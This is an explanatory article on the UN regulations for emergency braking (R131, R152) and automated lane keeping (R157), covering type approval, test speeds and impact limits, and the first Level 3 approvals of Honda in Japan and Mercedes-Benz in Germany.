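# UN Emergency-Braking and Lane-Keeping Regulations and the First Approved Level 3 Cars in Japan and Germany

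## Automation levels, type approval and the first approved cars

A Level 3 car can do all the driving under set conditions, usually in slow motorway traffic, while the driver looks away from the road, but the driver must take over when the system signals. Japan's transport ministry approved the first such system for a production car, made by Honda, in November 2020. Germany's federal motor transport authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), approved a Mercedes-Benz system in December 2021.

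Much of the thinking about what such a system must prove took place in Geneva at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UN body that writes technical rules that dozens of countries apply to vehicles on their markets. Advanced emergency braking systems (AEBS) brake by themselves when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. One WP.29 regulation covers these systems in trucks and buses, and another, R152, covers them in cars and vans. A separate regulation, R157, covers automated lane keeping systems (ALKS), which steer, accelerate and brake within a motorway lane for long periods without driver input.

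### Who has to watch the road

The level numbers come from SAE International, a US-based association of engineers, and run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a system that can drive wherever a person could). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides the moment-to-moment work of driving into steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to what appears on it. At Levels 2, 3 and 4, the driver's role depends mostly on whether the driver or the system does the third task.

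At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed at the same time, but it cannot recognise every event, so the driver must supervise throughout and step in when necessary. At Level 3 the system watches the road. SAE calls the human the "fallback-ready user", who need not supervise but must respond to a request to take over (which R157 calls a transition demand) and should also notice an obvious mechanical failure, such as a broken suspension part. SAE's one-page chart (2021) shortens this to "When the feature requests, you must drive." At Level 4 the system watches the road and also handles its own failures, for instance by pulling onto the hard shoulder and stopping, so the people inside are passengers and may sleep.

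SAE does not expect a Level 3 system to cope if the human fails to respond, but R157 requires the car to stop by itself in a minimum risk manoeuvre.

SAE's definition of Level 2 turns on supervision, and the position of the driver's hands does not come into it. A maker can therefore let drivers take their hands off the wheel and still have a Level 2 system, as General Motors does with Super Cruise, which uses a camera to check that the driver keeps looking ahead. Eyes-off driving is a bigger step, because the driver stops being responsible for noticing the stationary car in the lane. It begins at Level 3. News reports tend to blur the two. Reuters' *Germany clears Mercedes-Benz's hands-free drive system* (2021) put the hands in the headline, although the novelty was that drivers could turn their attention to something else. The UN rules keep them apart, with supervised systems under UNECE's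 *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver control assistance systems. (UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, is the parent body of WP.29.)

SAE leaves emergency braking out of its automation levels because it intervenes only briefly and does not change the driver's role. However, SAE counts crash avoidance as part of what a system must do once it does all the driving. A Level 3 system must therefore brake for sudden obstacles with nobody else watching the road, whereas at Level 2 such braking backs up a driver who should already be watching.

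The maker of a driving feature assigns its automation level, which describes what the maker designed the feature to do. According to SAE, no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. If the user of a Level 3 feature improperly falls asleep, the feature is still Level 3 and the sleeper is still, on paper, the fallback-ready user. A maker that tells an authority its car is Level 3 is describing how driving is divided between the car and its user, without giving evidence that the car can do its part.

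### How a vehicle type gets its approval

In most of the world outside North America, that evidence goes to an official before the car goes on sale. Type approval is an authority's certification that a vehicle type meets a regulation. A treaty, the 1958 Agreement, sets out the steps for UN regulations. The United Nations (2016) published its current text as Revision 3.

The maker first applies to the approval authority of one country and may not apply for the same type in another. With the application, it submits drawings, a detailed description and as many vehicles as the tests need. The authority must then select the variant likely to perform worst in the tests and record its reasons.

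A technical service is a testing body designated by the authority. It carries out the tests in its own facilities or supervises them at the maker's. It must be free of influence from interested parties, but the authority may act as its own technical service, and a maker may act as one where a regulation expressly permits it. Computer simulation can replace a physical test only where the regulation provides for it.

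If the type passes and the maker has shown that its factory can keep producing identical cars, the authority grants the approval and gives it a number. In one of the treaty's examples, `E4*58R00/00*0004*02`, E4 stands for the Netherlands and 58 for the regulation. The `00/00` means that the approval follows the regulation's original version, 0004 that it is the fourth such approval from the Netherlands, and 02 that the Dutch authority has since extended it twice. A shortened form of the number appears in the approval mark on the vehicle.

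After approval, the authority reviews the maker's production controls at least every three years, and its inspectors may pick samples at random. The maker must report any change to the approved type, and the authority decides whether the change needs new tests. Mercedes-Benz went through this process to raise the maximum speed of Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, to 95 km/h. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Mercedes-Benz erhält Genehmigung für hochautomatisiertes Fahren bis 95 km/h* (2024), the testing company ran the approval tests as technical service and the KBA then granted an extended approval.

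New technology puts some strain on the procedure, because an authority may have to interpret a regulation before any practice has formed. An authority that faces a significant question of interpretation must send its proposed answer to the other authorities and give them fourteen days to reply. The KBA granted the first approval under R157, so it had no earlier decision to follow.

In the United States, by contrast, no official approves a car before sale, according to the *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The maker itself certifies that the vehicle meets the applicable federal safety standards, and the law requires it to use "reasonable care" in doing so. NHTSA checks afterwards, and its enforcement office says the agency has had a compliance testing programme since 1968. In a Federal Register notice, NHTSA (2020) held that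 the test procedures in the standards apply to the agency's own checks.

The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for American carmakers, calls the American system "trust-but verify" and type approval "verify-but-trust". It argues that many makers find the American system harder to satisfy, because NHTSA can test any new car from a dealer's lot and a prudent maker therefore builds in a margin. The council has an interest in saying so, but the incentive it describes is plausible. That incentive depends on having a standard to test against. Equipment that no standard covers needs no certificate, and NHTSA can act on it only once somebody finds a safety defect. Type approval also depends on its rules, since an official sees evidence in advance, but mainly the evidence that the regulation requires.

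### The 1958 Agreement and the limits of an approval

A maker needs to apply for approval in only one country because the other parties to the 1958 Agreement that apply the same regulation must recognise the approval "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking". The Agreement has 62 parties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 that apply R157, including Japan, Germany and the European Union. The United States, Canada and China are not parties. They take part in the forum's work under a separate 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

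A country that finds that an approved car does not meet the regulation must raise this with the authority that issued the approval. While that authority corrects the problem, the country may ban the car's sale and use on its own territory if the fault is technical.

New regulations need a four-fifths majority of the countries present and voting. The UN then notifies every party, and the regulation enters into force unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It does not bind countries that object. WP.29 adopted R157 on 24 June 2020, the UN sent out its notification on 22 July, and the regulation entered into force exactly six months later, on 22 January 2021.

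Regulations change, and each approval applies to a particular version. Smaller changes come as supplements and larger ones as a numbered series of amendments, though the dividing line can be surprising. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, lists three supplements to the original R157, the last of which extended it to goods vehicles. Raising the top speed from 60 to 130 km/h required a new series, the 01 series. R152 also has a 01 series, for more demanding pedestrian tests, and a 02 series, for collisions with bicycles.

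Countries must accept approvals to the latest version of a regulation. An authority may still grant approvals to an older version, but once any transition period ends, other countries may refuse them. "Approved under R157" is therefore an incomplete description unless it includes the version. In December 2021 it could only mean the original series, which had a limit of 60 km/h. The 95 km/h that Mercedes-Benz reached three years later exceeds that limit.

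Mutual recognition under the Agreement obliges countries to accept approvals "for the placement in their markets", which means that an approved Level 3 car may go on sale as built. Each country's own traffic law still decides whether the driver may read a newspaper, and the approval does not lift any duty under that law to watch the road. Mercedes-Benz announced its approval in a press release that Automotive World ran as *Mercedes-Benz receives world's first internationally valid system approval for conditionally automated driving*. The company said there that it could offer the system internationally "provided that national legislation allows it".

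Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow Level 3 systems, which let drivers look away from the road. But a Bundestag paper from before the Mercedes-Benz approval reported that no car with the automated functions the act permits had yet reached German roads, and that the government knew of no application for one. A Level 3 car needs both vehicle approval and permission under traffic law, and getting one does not guarantee the other.

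### From emergency braking to automated driving

The UN texts and the two approvals overlapped in time, and the order of events matters.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The UN regulation on AEBS for trucks and buses, R131, enters into force |
| 22 January 2020 | R152, on AEBS for cars and vans, enters into force |
| 24 June 2020 | WP.29 adopts R157, on ALKS |
| 11 November 2020 | Japan approves Honda's Level 3 system |
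| 22 January 2021 | R157 enters into force, with a limit of 60 km/h |
| 2 December 2021 | The KBA approves Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system |
| 4 January 2023 | The 01 series of amendments raises the limit in R157 to 130 km/h |
| June 2026 | WP.29 adopts a regulation for automated driving systems in general |

The last entry, the ADS regulation, also covers driverless vehicles and is numbered 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It is not yet in force. UN News expected it to enter into force in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but CTV News reported that François Guichard, secretary of the WP.29 working party on automated vehicles, gave January 2027 as the target. Only the January date fits the six-month period for objections.

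People who write these rules sometimes also apply them. Richard Damm was president of the KBA when it approved the Mercedes-Benz system on 2 December 2021 (Hübner, 2021, *World's first approval for automatic lane-keeping system*), and in 2026 he chaired the working party responsible for the ADS regulation.

Japan approved Honda's car after R157 had been adopted but ten weeks before it entered into force. No country could yet issue an approval under the regulation, so Japan must have acted under its own law, even if that law had already taken in much of the UN text. Almost thirteen months later, Germany's KBA granted Mercedes-Benz an approval under R157 itself. Both approvals raise the questions of what counted as proof that a car may drive itself and how far the UN texts defined it.

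In the German case, the file that would answer this most directly is closed to the public. Under the 1958 Agreement, other approval authorities can ask for the information behind a decision, but the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (2023) refused when a member of the public asked for copies of the documents on the Mercedes-Benz system. The public can therefore consult only the regulations and whatever authorities, testers and makers have chosen to publish. The oldest and simplest kind of proof in the regulations is the emergency-braking test, in which a car drives towards a target on a track and the testers record whether it stops in time and, if not, its impact speed.

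## What the emergency-braking regulations test

R131 regulates emergency-braking systems in buses with more than eight passenger seats and goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes. Like R152 for cars and vans, it requires the system to warn the driver as well as brake.

R152 is an "if-fitted" regulation. It sets out what an emergency-braking system must do if a maker installs one, and each country decides whether to require one. The EU made the systems compulsory through its own laws, in stages between November 2013 and November 2018 for certain trucks and buses and from July 2022 for cars and vans, according to the German Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport. Australia copied R131 into national law for heavy vehicles, but the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 97/00* (2022) exempts articulated buses, buses designed for standing passengers, off-road vehicles and anything with four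 or more axles. IGARR's *Australia* (2026) reported that an Australian minister approved the latest version of the national rule for cars and vans, which is based on R152, on 12 March 2026.

A maker can also apply for R152's car, pedestrian and bicycle tests separately, and the letters C, P and B in the approval mark show which ones the vehicle passed. A car with only a C has an R152 approval but may not brake for a child crossing the road. The consultation draft of the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02*, the latest Australian version, would require every vehicle to pass all three tests.

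### Trucks and buses

For years the truck test was lenient. *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles*, a 2021 presentation by Patrick Seiniger of Germany's federal road research institute, describes the test under the 01 series of R131. A truck drove at 80 km/h towards a target. It had to avoid a moving target that it was closing on at 67 km/h. If the target was stationary, the truck only had to slow by 20 km/h, so it could hit the end of a traffic jam at 60 km/h and still pass. There was no pedestrian test.

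Regulators have a reason not to require very early braking, because the system cannot predict whether the driver is about to steer around the obstacle, and needless braking endangers the traffic behind. Seiniger therefore considers automatic braking safe only once the driver can no longer steer clear, which is about one second before impact for a car and two seconds for a truck, at almost any speed.

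But that reasoning does not justify the 20 km/h figure. Two seconds before hitting a stationary target at 80 km/h, a truck is 44 metres away. Steady braking at 5.6 m/s², which is hard but not extreme on a dry road, would stop it in time. In Seiniger's track tests, a truck with standard 2021 equipment performed far better than the regulation required. The German ministry adds that the institute's motorway research found no false warnings or false braking except in a few cases at construction sites.

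The 02 series, in force since January 2023, requires earlier braking and much larger speed reductions for stationary vehicles, and it adds requirements for pedestrians. It applies to new types from September 2025 and to all new vehicles from September 2028. In January 2022 the Czech expert welcomed the proposal but said it did not match the current state of the art, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R131*. Seiniger's results on pedestrians support him. One slide reads "Technology does not do much yet," though avoidance from about 20 km/h seemed possible. In September 2025 the Canadian and Danish delegates were still discussing how mature pedestrian detection on trucks was, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations*.

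### The track tests for cars and vans

The Australian draft reproduces R152 with its amendments up to January 2026. The system must work between 10 and 60 km/h for a car ahead and between 20 and 60 km/h for pedestrians and cyclists, whatever the load. Once it detects an imminent collision, it must command a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². The test surface must allow 9 m/s², or the vehicle's maximum if that is lower, so the required braking is well short of an emergency stop.

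The warning must use at least two of sound, light and touch. With a car ahead, it must come at least 0.8 seconds before the braking. This timing requirement applies only at speeds where the system cannot prevent the collision, and only if the system can foresee the collision that early. For pedestrians and cyclists, the warning may come when the braking starts.

In every test the car drives straight at the target or at the point where the two would meet, and the measured part begins at least four seconds before they would collide. The prescribed speeds given here are for passenger cars; some of those for vans are slightly lower.

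| Target | Movement of the target | Test speeds, lightly loaded (km/h) | Test speeds, fully loaded (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Stationary | 20, 42, 60 | 20, 40, 60 |
| Car | Driving ahead at 20 km/h | 30, 60 | 30, 60 |
| Child pedestrian | Crossing at 5 km/h | 20, 42, 60 | 20, 40, 60 |
| Adult cyclist | Crossing at 15 km/h | 20, 40, 60 | 20, 38, 60 |

For each speed the regulation sets a maximum impact speed, so a car can sometimes pass without stopping in time. The next table gives these limits for passenger cars, with the original pedestrian limits from the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) in the last column. For a moving target, "speed" means the closing speed. Between two listed speeds, the limit for the higher one applies.

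| Speed (km/h) | Car or pedestrian, current text | Cyclist, current text | Pedestrian, original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 (10 fully loaded) | 25 |
| 42 | 0 (10 fully loaded) | 25 | not listed |
| 45 | 15 | 25 | 30 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| 55 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| 60 | 35 | 40 | 45 |

A car that approaches a stationary car at 60 km/h is therefore allowed to hit it at up to 35 km/h. It must not touch the moving target at all, because it never closes on that target at more than 40 km/h.

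Testers run each combination of target, speed and load twice. If one run fails, they may repeat it once, and the car needs two good runs. Failed runs may not exceed 10 per cent in the car tests, 10 per cent in the pedestrian tests and 20 per cent in the bicycle tests. The car tests come to at least 20 runs, so two may fail. This is a modest demand on reliability, since a system that failed one run in ten at random would still pass the car tests about 58 per cent of the time. The regulation makes up for some of this by requiring the maker and the technical service to analyse the cause of every failed run, after which the technical service may test other speeds. The maker must also provide documents showing that the system performs reliably.

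At the manufacturer's request, simulation can replace up to 70 per cent of the car and pedestrian tests if the manufacturer shows that its simulation reproduces physical results. At least one test of each variant must still be physical.

### How late the brakes may start

The permitted impact speed limits how late the car may begin to brake. A car that slows from speed *v* to impact speed *u* at a constant deceleration *a* covers a distance of (*v*² − *u*²) / (2*a*). Dividing this distance by *v* gives the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) by which braking must begin.

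In the 60 km/h row, *v* is 16.67 m/s, *u* is 9.72 m/s (35 km/h) and *a* is 5 m/s². The distance is (277.8 − 94.5) / 10, or 18.3 metres, which the car would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking. A system that brakes at the required minimum must start at least 1.1 seconds before the projected impact, and slightly earlier in practice because brakes take a moment to build up force.

The same calculation for the other rows from 40 km/h upwards gives between 1.0 and 1.2 seconds, close to Seiniger's figure for the point at which a driver can no longer steer clear. The limits seem to assume that the system starts braking about a second before impact, at 5 m/s². A faster car can lose a smaller share of its speed in that time, so the permitted impact speed rises.

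A car can avoid hitting the target by braking at 9 m/s² from the same 18.3 metres away, because it would stop in 15.4 metres.

The other side of the bargain is that the car should not brake for nothing. An annex to R152 describes four situations in which a system could easily misread the road:

- The car turns across an intersection in front of an oncoming car that has stopped to turn.
- The car ahead slows down and turns off while the test car goes straight on.
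- The car takes a tight bend with a parked vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicycle just beyond the guard rail.
- The car changes lanes in front of a roadworks sign.

In the example of the bend, the car is travelling at about 21 km/h and is at most 1.1 seconds from the object when its path clears it. At that speed, a system braking at 5 m/s² could wait until 0.6 seconds before impact, so it has roughly half a second to detect that the road curves. These situations do not have to be tested on a track. The maker explains its strategy and supplies evidence, which may be simulation results, and the technical service can ask for a demonstration. A system could therefore pass after physical tests of its braking, with mainly documents to show that it avoids braking unnecessarily.

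### How the pedestrian test became stricter

The original R152 required a car to avoid a pedestrian only at speeds up to 30 km/h, and allowed a car travelling at 60 km/h to hit one at up to 45 km/h. The 01 series entered into force in September 2020, and its requirements were phased in from May 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It gave passenger cars the same limits for pedestrians as for a stationary car, with no contact at speeds up to 40 km/h and an impact at no more than 35 km/h from 60 km/h. Since May 2026, countries no longer have to accept approvals to the original version for vehicles that the change affects.

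Lowering the impact-speed limit by 10 km/h requires the system to recognise the child sooner. By the formula above, at 60 km/h the original limit let the brakes start 0.7 seconds before impact, while the new one requires them to start 1.1 seconds before. The dummy walks at 1.4 metres per second towards a point in front of the middle of the car. At 0.7 seconds it is a metre from that point, about level with the side of a car 1.8 metres wide. At 1.1 seconds it is a metre and a half away, still about 60 centimetres outside the car's path, so the system has to predict that the child will keep walking.

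The 02 series added bicycles in September 2021, and they are an even harder test. A cyclist at 15 km/h is still almost three metres outside the car's path when the brakes must start. This may be why the limits for bicycles are looser and the rules allow more failed runs.

### The American standard

The United States uses a simpler criterion, that the car must not touch the target. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* applies to vehicles built from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small makers. With a stopped car ahead, the tester may choose any speed from 10 to 80 km/h, or from 70 to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. In another test, which has no counterpart in R152, both cars travel at 50 or 80 km/h, 12 to 40 metres apart, and then the car in front brakes hard.

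Avoiding a stationary car from 80 km/h takes harder braking than the R152 minimum of 5 m/s². At that rate the car would need 49 metres to stop and would have to start braking 2.2 seconds before impact, when a driver could still easily steer round the obstacle. At 9 m/s² it could start braking 1.2 seconds before impact. The American rule thus pushes makers towards very hard braking that starts a little earlier than the UN limits imply. Its false-alarm tests include one with a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, where the system may not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking.

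The American standard also has pedestrian tests in near-total darkness, at 0.2 lux or less, run separately with dipped and full-beam headlights. R152 requires more than 2,000 lux for its pedestrian tests, which means daylight. R152 is stricter in other respects. It tests cars at their maximum mass, whereas the American standard limits the load to 277 kg, and it includes cyclists, which the American standard leaves out.

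### What cars on sale could do

Canada has no emergency-braking regulation, so its transport ministry could measure systems that makers had not tuned to a domestic test. *Automatic Emergency Braking*, by Anctil, Charlebois and colleagues, reports on 54 cars, SUVs and pickups from 26 makers and model years 2013 to 2022, which the ministry bought without the makers' knowledge. The team used driving robots in most cases and typically raised the speed step by step until the car hit the target. They then compared the results with the limits in R152.

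According to the paper's results table, 37 per cent of models met the UN limits for a stopped car ahead, but according to its conclusion less than a third did. About half met the limits for a slower car ahead. Around nine in ten met the American voluntary commitment of the time, which called only for a modest reduction in speed.

Only seven cars took the UN pedestrian test, and four of them (57 per cent) passed. The team also ran tests from Euro NCAP, the European consumer rating programme. In the test where parked cars hid a child until the last moment, 4 per cent stayed within the limits. R152 has no such test because its pedestrian limits apply only when the view is unobstructed, although Anctil and colleagues consider the hidden child the most realistic urban case.

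The failure rates are a poor guide to cars on sale today because most of these models predate R152, their makers may never have designed them to meet it, and the sample was not random. Performance also improved. From model year 2018 on, every car tested avoided the slower car at all the speeds tried, and the best could avoid a stopped car from 60 km/h. The UN regulation allows an impact at up to 35 km/h in a test from 60 km/h, so these results suggest that the best systems now do much better than it requires.

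In the test with the slower car ahead, some cars braked to a complete stop when matching its speed would have been enough. Anctil and colleagues warn that this could cause a rear-end collision. The four false-reaction situations in R152 would not reveal such excessive braking.

How much a test score matters on the road is harder to establish. Anctil and colleagues cite an American estimate that emergency braking cut front-to-rear crashes by about half in cars of model years 2015 to 2020. If the Canadian sample is representative, many of those cars would have failed the UN test with a stopped car, so a system can prevent crashes without meeting the UN limits. By their count, only 30 per cent of deaths in Canadian rear-end crashes occurred at speeds up to 60 km/h, the top of the R152 range, though records gave a speed for just ten of the 72 deaths.

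### Targets, darkness and the driver

R152 tests a car against another car, and its limits apply only when the vehicle ahead is a passenger car. UNECE's *Regulation No 131* (2014) also uses a mass-produced passenger car as the target when testing trucks. The Canadian team found negligible differences between the car-shaped dummies in use, but the back of a lorry is higher and often has open space beneath it.

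A Dutch analysis of 167 rear-end collisions on national roads between 2017 and 2024, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, suggests that the difference matters. In 40 of the collisions, almost a quarter, a passenger car ran into the back of a lorry or its trailer. Of those 40 cars, 23 slid partly under a trailer, nine of them in 2024 alone, though that number may be partly chance. The figures show that a common and dangerous kind of rear-end crash lies outside the test, so an R152 approval is no evidence of how a car would handle it. They do not show that emergency braking failed, since many cars on the road in those years had none.

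Night driving is a larger gap in the tests. In September 2026, the UN working group on emergency braking reviewed data showing that 60 to 70 per cent of pedestrian accidents happen at night, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group plans to add night tests with artificial lighting to R152, but these would not cover unlit roads.

These gaps are tolerable in a driver-assistance system because the driver is supposed to be watching. The introduction to R152 says that the regulation cannot cover all traffic conditions. Outside ideal conditions, the maker has to show only that the system does not switch itself off or unreasonably change its behaviour. Seiniger's slides describe the driver as "always in command". The driver can cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator hard or operating the indicator. If the maker provides an off switch, the driver can also turn the system off at up to 10 km/h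 until the next start.

Passing R152 is therefore evidence only that a car can brake automatically in a straight line for a few kinds of target in good light. The driver is still responsible for keeping a safe distance, dealing with vehicles that cut in and noticing trouble several seconds ahead.

R152 covers the case in which the driver has looked away. While an automated system such as ALKS controls the car's speed, the manufacturer may suspend emergency braking, or change its timing and force, without any signal to the driver. The car must still be able to avoid collisions at least as well as it would with emergency braking under manual driving.

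## What the lane-keeping regulation requires of the car

Under R157 the car takes over work that R152 leaves to the driver, such as keeping a safe distance and noticing hazards early enough to stop. The regulation has two main versions. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2022) is the original text with its first supplement. This version was in force when the KBA approved the Mercedes-Benz system. The 01 series, in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows higher speeds and lane changes. The rules on handover and driver monitoring are almost the same in both.

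### Where and when the system may drive

R157 confines ALKS to roads that pedestrians and cyclists may not use and on which a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. In practice that means motorways and similar roads. The system is off whenever the driver starts the car. The driver must switch it on deliberately, and it may become active only if:

- the driver is in the seat, belted and able to take over
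- the system has passed its self-check and has no failure that affects its safe operation
- the data recorder is working
- the weather and the road allow it
- the car is on a permitted type of road.

If one of these conditions lapses during the drive, the system must normally issue a transition demand at once. One example of a self-check in the regulation is that the system should have detected something at its full declared range at least once since the car started. A car with a dirty or misaligned sensor would probably fail this check. The maker decides how the car works out what kind of road it is on, though the approval form has an entry for maps and positioning.

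The system must also obey the traffic rules of the country in which it is driving. These rules differ between countries, which complicates mutual recognition of approvals. Under the 01 series, a form attached to each approval records for each country whether the maker has declared that the system was assessed against local traffic rules. An approval can therefore be valid in a country whose traffic rules were not considered in granting it. Presumably the maker would then keep the system switched off there.

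In July 2026 the international carmakers' association (OICA) and the European suppliers' association (CLEPA) proposed a clearer procedure, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) summarises. Manufacturers would have to explain how they identify each territory's traffic rules and what testing they did there. The approving authority would have to consult the other countries concerned at least 30 days before granting approval. The working party on automated vehicles backed an amended version in September 2026, and WP.29 is due to vote on it in March 2027.

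The original text mentions emergency vehicles only as an example of an unplanned event that requires a transition demand. France asked for an interpretation, and in September 2020 the working party agreed that the system should in principle detect approaching emergency vehicles. The 01 series explicitly requires the system to respond to them. It also lets the car leave its lane to help form a corridor for them where national rules or common practice call for one.

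### Keeping distance and stopping

When following another vehicle, the system must keep a time gap that increases with speed, from 1.0 second at 7 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. The minimum distance is the car's speed multiplied by that gap, which comes to 26.7 metres at 60 km/h (16.67 m/s). Trucks and buses need 2.4 seconds at that speed, or 40 metres. Above 60 km/h, R157 sets no figures, and the system must follow the distance rules of the country where the car is driving.

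The gap matters because the system must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can. If both cars brake equally hard from 60 km/h, the automated car can start braking 1.6 seconds after the other and still not touch it. If the car in front brakes at 9 m/s² and the automated car can manage only 5 m/s², the automated car has 42.1 metres in which to stop, which is the gap plus the 15.4 metres the other car travels while braking. It needs 27.8 metres to brake, so it can start about 0.9 seconds after the other.

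The guarantee does not apply if the other car has just cut in and shortened the gap. A separate formula, which belongs with the driver performance models, determines which cut-ins the system must handle without a collision. After a cut-in, the system must restore its following distance without harsh braking. The 01 series also asks makers to counter "string instability", in which each car in a line reacts a little more strongly than the one ahead, so that light braking at the front can bring cars at the back to a standstill.

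The rule for stationary obstacles is much stricter than in R152, which tolerates some impacts. At any speed at which it operates, the system must be able to stop the car completely before it reaches a stationary vehicle or road user or a blocked stretch of lane. If rain or fog shortens the range of its sensors, the system must lower its maximum speed so that it can still stop the car in time.

Pedestrians sometimes end up on motorways, for instance after a breakdown. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. This requirement is also stricter than R152's. It originally applied at every speed at which the system could operate, which then meant up to 60 km/h. The 01 series did not extend it to higher speeds, where the system need only "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision".

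A short calculation suggests why. A car braking at 5 m/s² from 130 km/h needs 130 metres to stop, which it would cover in 3.6 seconds without braking. A pedestrian walks five metres in that time. When the car had to start braking, the person would still be in the next lane or on the hard shoulder, and the system would have to predict that they would keep walking into the car's lane.

Any braking above 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre. The system may then use full braking power, and it must continue the manoeuvre until the danger has passed or the driver has switched the system off. The system may delay the switch-off until the danger has passed. In situations these rules do not cover, the system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

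### From 60 to 130 km/h

Germany proposed raising the speed limit to 130 km/h in September 2020, three months after WP.29 adopted R157 and before the regulation was in force. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, eleven delegations were broadly in favour, including France, the United Kingdom, China and the European Commission. Switzerland opposed it because it was already revising its traffic rules on the assumption of a 60 km/h limit. Japan, which approved Honda's system seven weeks later, did not support the proposal, and neither did Canada or the United States. All three cited the framework document in which WP.29 had set its priorities for automated vehicles.

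WP.29 adopted the higher limit in June 2022, after the working party had combined it with rules for lane changes.

| | Original text | 01 series |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Passenger cars; trucks and buses added by a supplement in June 2022 | Cars, vans, trucks and buses |
| Maximum speed | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Forward detection range | At least 46 m | At least 46 m at 60 km/h, rising to 150 m at 130 km/h |
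| Lane changes | None | Optional up to 60 km/h; above that, the car must be able to change lane in a minimum risk manoeuvre |
| Steering around a sudden obstacle | Only within the lane | May cross the lane marking if that is at least as safe as braking |
| Place of the final stop | In the lane | Wherever the risk is lowest, including the hard shoulder |

The extension to a wider range of vehicles is not strictly part of the 01 series, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* dates it to about six months before that series entered into force. The drafting group had limited the first version to passenger cars to finish on time, and the industry then asked for other vehicles to be included. Future Transport News' *UN regulation on automated lane keeping systems extended to trucks* adds that the sensors of heavy vehicles must cover the full length of the tractor and trailer.

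Under the original text, a car whose driver does not respond stops in its lane. That is tolerable in a traffic jam, where the vehicles behind are also slow, but much more dangerous when they are approaching at 130 km/h. A car that keeps its lane automatically above 60 km/h must therefore be able to change lanes by itself to reach the hard shoulder. It may still stop in its lane if there is no hard shoulder or if traffic blocks the way.

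Cars and vans may also change lane in ordinary driving, for instance to overtake. When they do, the system must not force a vehicle approaching from behind to brake harder than 3 m/s². If its sensors detect no such vehicle, it must assume that one is just beyond their range, travelling 30 km/h faster than the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

On a German motorway without a speed limit, a car approaching from behind is assumed to travel at 160 km/h. If an automated car at 100 km/h changes lanes to overtake a lorry, the approaching car would gain 6.7 metres on it in the 0.4 seconds that the rule allows for a reaction and another 46.3 metres while braking. Because 27.8 metres must remain between the two cars at the end, the sensors must reach at least 81 metres to the rear. But a car arriving at 200 km/h from just beyond that range would have to brake at about 5.5 m/s² merely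 to avoid a collision. Longer-range sensors would make this less likely, and the system may break off a lane change that has become unsafe.

WP.29 narrowed the rule in June 2025 with a fourth supplement, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). A system may now make ordinary lane changes only on roads where it can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle. Motorcyclists had been uneasy about such manoeuvres from the start. FEMA, the European motorcyclists' federation, said in *United Nations will allow automated cars to manoeuvre at higher speeds* (2022) that motorcyclists' safety must have "the highest priority" in them.

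Until September 2027, countries must keep accepting approvals first issued under the original version before September 2023. The ADS regulation may eventually replace R157 for some systems. A proposal that went to the June 2026 session, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt a lane-keeping system from R157 if it already has an approval under the ADS regulation.

### How far ahead the sensors must reach

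R157 ties the maximum speed that a manufacturer may declare to a minimum forward detection range, because the car must detect any obstacle from far enough away to stop behind it. The first two columns of the table come from the 01 series. The third column is the distance the car needs to stop at 5 m/s², the deceleration on which the regulation bases its figures. The last column is how long the car can travel at its maximum speed before it must start braking.

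| Maximum speed (km/h) | Required range (m) | Braking distance at 5 m/s² (m) | Time left before braking (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 46 | 27.8 | 1.1 |
| 70 | 50 | 37.8 | 0.6 |
| 80 | 60 | 49.4 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 75 | 62.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 90 | 77.2 | 0.5 |
| 110 | 110 | 93.4 | 0.5 |
| 120 | 130 | 111.1 | 0.6 |
| 130 | 150 | 130.4 | 0.5 |

At 60 km/h, 46 metres minus 27.8 metres leaves 18.2 metres, which the car covers in 1.1 seconds. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), 150 metres minus 130.4 metres leaves 19.6 metres, which takes little more than half a second to cover. For speeds between the rows, the maker interpolates, so the 95 km/h that Mercedes-Benz reached in 2024 requires 82.5 metres.

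The drafters seem to have allowed about half a second in the new rows, half of what the old 60 km/h figure gives. This is less alarming than it looks, because R157 defines the detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target and generate a control signal, allowing for sensor wear. The system should therefore have recognised the target before the half second begins, leaving mainly the time the brakes need to build up force. A dry road adds a further margin, since a car that can brake at 9 m/s² needs only 72 metres to stop from 130 km/h.

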